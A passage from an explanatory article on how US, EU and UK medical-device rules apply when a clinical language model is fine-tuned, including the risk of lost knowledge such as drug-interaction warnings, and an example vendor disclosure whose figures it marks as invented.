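People who disagree about much else support this argument. In comments to Spichak, Gilles Frydman, who founded one of the first online patient communities, dismissed benchmark comparisons because they do not measure patients' care. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency makes clear that the manufacturer must evaluate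 the finished device, not the underlying model.

If a hospital making its first purchase has tested the whole system on the questions its clinicians ask and found it accurate enough, a higher score for an unusable base model is generally no reason to reject the system. For example, GPT-4's base model did better on medical exams than the public version, but the base model was not available to clinics.

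Comparing a tuned model with its parent, the model it was tuned from, matters when the safety evidence comes from tests of the parent. Suppose a vendor tests a model on 3,000 questions about drug interactions, tunes it to sound friendlier, and keeps the old result in its brochure. The vendor has not tested the deployed system on drug interactions. Anyone who objects that only the deployed system matters should therefore reject the brochure's claim and support retesting.

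Knowledge lost from the parent model also matters when a hospital replaces one version with another, because clinicians have already been using the parent. A pharmacist who has checked its warnings about simvastatin many times may have stopped checking them. If the new version omits those warnings, the pharmacist may rely on it where it is now wrong, even if it scores higher on average.

A developer also has to consider whether it could have built a safer version. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, self-distillation prevented most of the loss that ordinary fine-tuning caused. A developer who tested only an ordinarily tuned model might have accepted it without learning that a better one was possible. This argument is weaker in medicine, where nobody has shown that self-distillation works as well.

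### What the FDA requires

In the United States, the FDA's requirements depend on whether the software is legally a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. Excluded software must support a health professional's decisions and let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for the exclusion. The agency's device policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers.

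The FDA relaxed its interpretation in January 2026. It no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is "clinically appropriate". Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the agency does not define this term.

If a product meets the conditions of the exclusion, FDA device rules do not require its developer to retest it after fine-tuning. The safeguard is the clinician's own review, which may work when the software cites a page stating that simvastatin and clarithromycin must not be taken together. Review works badly when the model omits a warning, because the clinician sees no recommendation to review.

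If the software is a device, the manufacturer has to verify design changes under the FDA's quality rules, and fine-tuning is plainly a design change. The manufacturer may also have to apply to the agency again. Many devices reach the American market through a 510(k), a submission showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already sold. The FDA's guidance *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) covers when an update requires a new submission. Scott Gottlieb, then the FDA's commissioner, said in a statement quoted by Healthcare Dive that one is required if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if the intended use changes in a major way.

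This standard is hard to apply to a language model without comparing the versions before and after tuning. A manufacturer that looks only at average accuracy may conclude that a round of tuning had no significant effect and that it need not make a submission. A list of the answers that went from right to wrong might lead it to the opposite conclusion.

A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan for the FDA to review along with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test them and what effects they may have. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that the manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new application for each. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The manufacturer must still carry out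 the tests it promised. These could include checking every lost answer about a dangerous drug interaction, and an FDA reviewer could ask for that.

Changes made by another company are harder to control. Many products rely on a model that a company such as OpenAI or Google can update. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that a design change after release triggers verification, but that generative AI may drift without any distinct change. The agency has asked how manufacturers should detect outside updates, and contracts and technical controls are among the possibilities.

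Several ideas in the FDA's discussion paper are relevant to knowledge loss. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), they include repeating benchmark tests regularly, having clinicians review samples, and running silent trials alongside normal care. The agency is also considering how closely to supervise updates. The options range from having manufacturers record an update in their own files to requiring FDA authorisation in advance.

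Another idea is to let the maker of a general model describe it to the FDA in a confidential file that device manufacturers can refer to. This could encourage the claim that a product "uses an FDA-reviewed model". Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that submitting a file would not authorise the model for use in any device, and that each manufacturer would still have to show that its own device is safe and effective.

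None of these ideas is in force. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. It has drawn more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs. Covington says formal policy could take months or years. Meanwhile, in January 2026, the agency withdrew its older guidance on the clinical evaluation of software that is itself a medical device, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*.

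### What EU law requires

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 has no equivalent of the American exclusion. If a maker intends its software to inform decisions about a patient's diagnosis or treatment, the software is generally a device, even if a doctor can check its reasoning. It falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it or its maker's quality system.

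The manufacturer must validate the software and keep its clinical evaluation up to date throughout the device's life. A manufacturer that fine-tunes the model must therefore produce evidence about the new version. Whether the notified body reviews that evidence before release depends on the device and the change. Manufacturers must tell the notified body about planned substantial changes to their quality system or range of devices. For devices in the highest risk class, they also need its approval for changes that could affect safety or performance. A hospital that tunes a device it has bought can take on the manufacturer's legal duties if the change might affect compliance. The European Commission proposed amendments to the regulation in December 2025, so some of these rules may change.

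The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds a second set of duties for high-risk AI systems, which include medical devices that need assessment by a notified body and safety components of those devices. The provider must assess the system again after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's purpose. Unplanned fine-tuning could qualify, but tuning that the provider had described and assessed in advance might not.

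These duties do not apply yet. EU lawmakers postponed them to December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists separately, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Once they apply, the Act will require providers to state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but not how many questions it gets wrong that the previous version answered correctly.

### What the MHRA asks

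The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which publishes the warning about simvastatin, also regulates medical devices in the United Kingdom. In Great Britain it applies the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. Manufacturers who change a device must show that it still meets the safety requirements. For devices above the lowest risk class, they must also tell an approved body, the British counterpart of a notified body, about substantial changes.

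Much British decision-support software has been in the lowest class, where manufacturers declare their own products compliant. They have to evaluate a newly tuned version, but no outside organisation checks the evaluation before release. Since June 2025, stricter rules have required manufacturers to monitor devices in use and report serious incidents. Monitoring can reveal that a model has lost a fact only after someone has received a wrong answer and noticed the error.

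In October 2023, the MHRA, FDA and Health Canada jointly published non-binding principles for change control plans. Under these principles, manufacturers should limit each plan to specific changes, base it on risk and evidence, be open about it with users, and monitor the device throughout its life. A plan that limits lost answers by severity would fit the principles, though they do not recommend one.

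### A claim the evidence supports

A developer can meet the American, European and British rules without counting lost answers, meaning questions the old version answered correctly and the new version gets wrong. A hospital that wants this count should ask for it in its contract. The developer should report both how many errors the new version makes, which matters to every patient, and how many of the old version's correct answers it kept. The figures in this example are invented, and the upper limit comes from the formula given earlier for a test that finds no losses.

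> We made version 2 by tuning version 1 in October 2026. We asked both versions the same 640 questions about potentially fatal prescribing errors in adults, ten times each, with the prompt and documents that our customers use. Version 1 reliably answered 600 correctly. Version 2 reliably answered the same 600 and 12 others correctly, and we list all 28 that it got wrong. If these questions are independent and representative, version 2 has lost at most 0.5% of version 1's correct answers on this subject, at 95% confidence. We did not test children's doses or languages other than English. These results do not apply to any later version.
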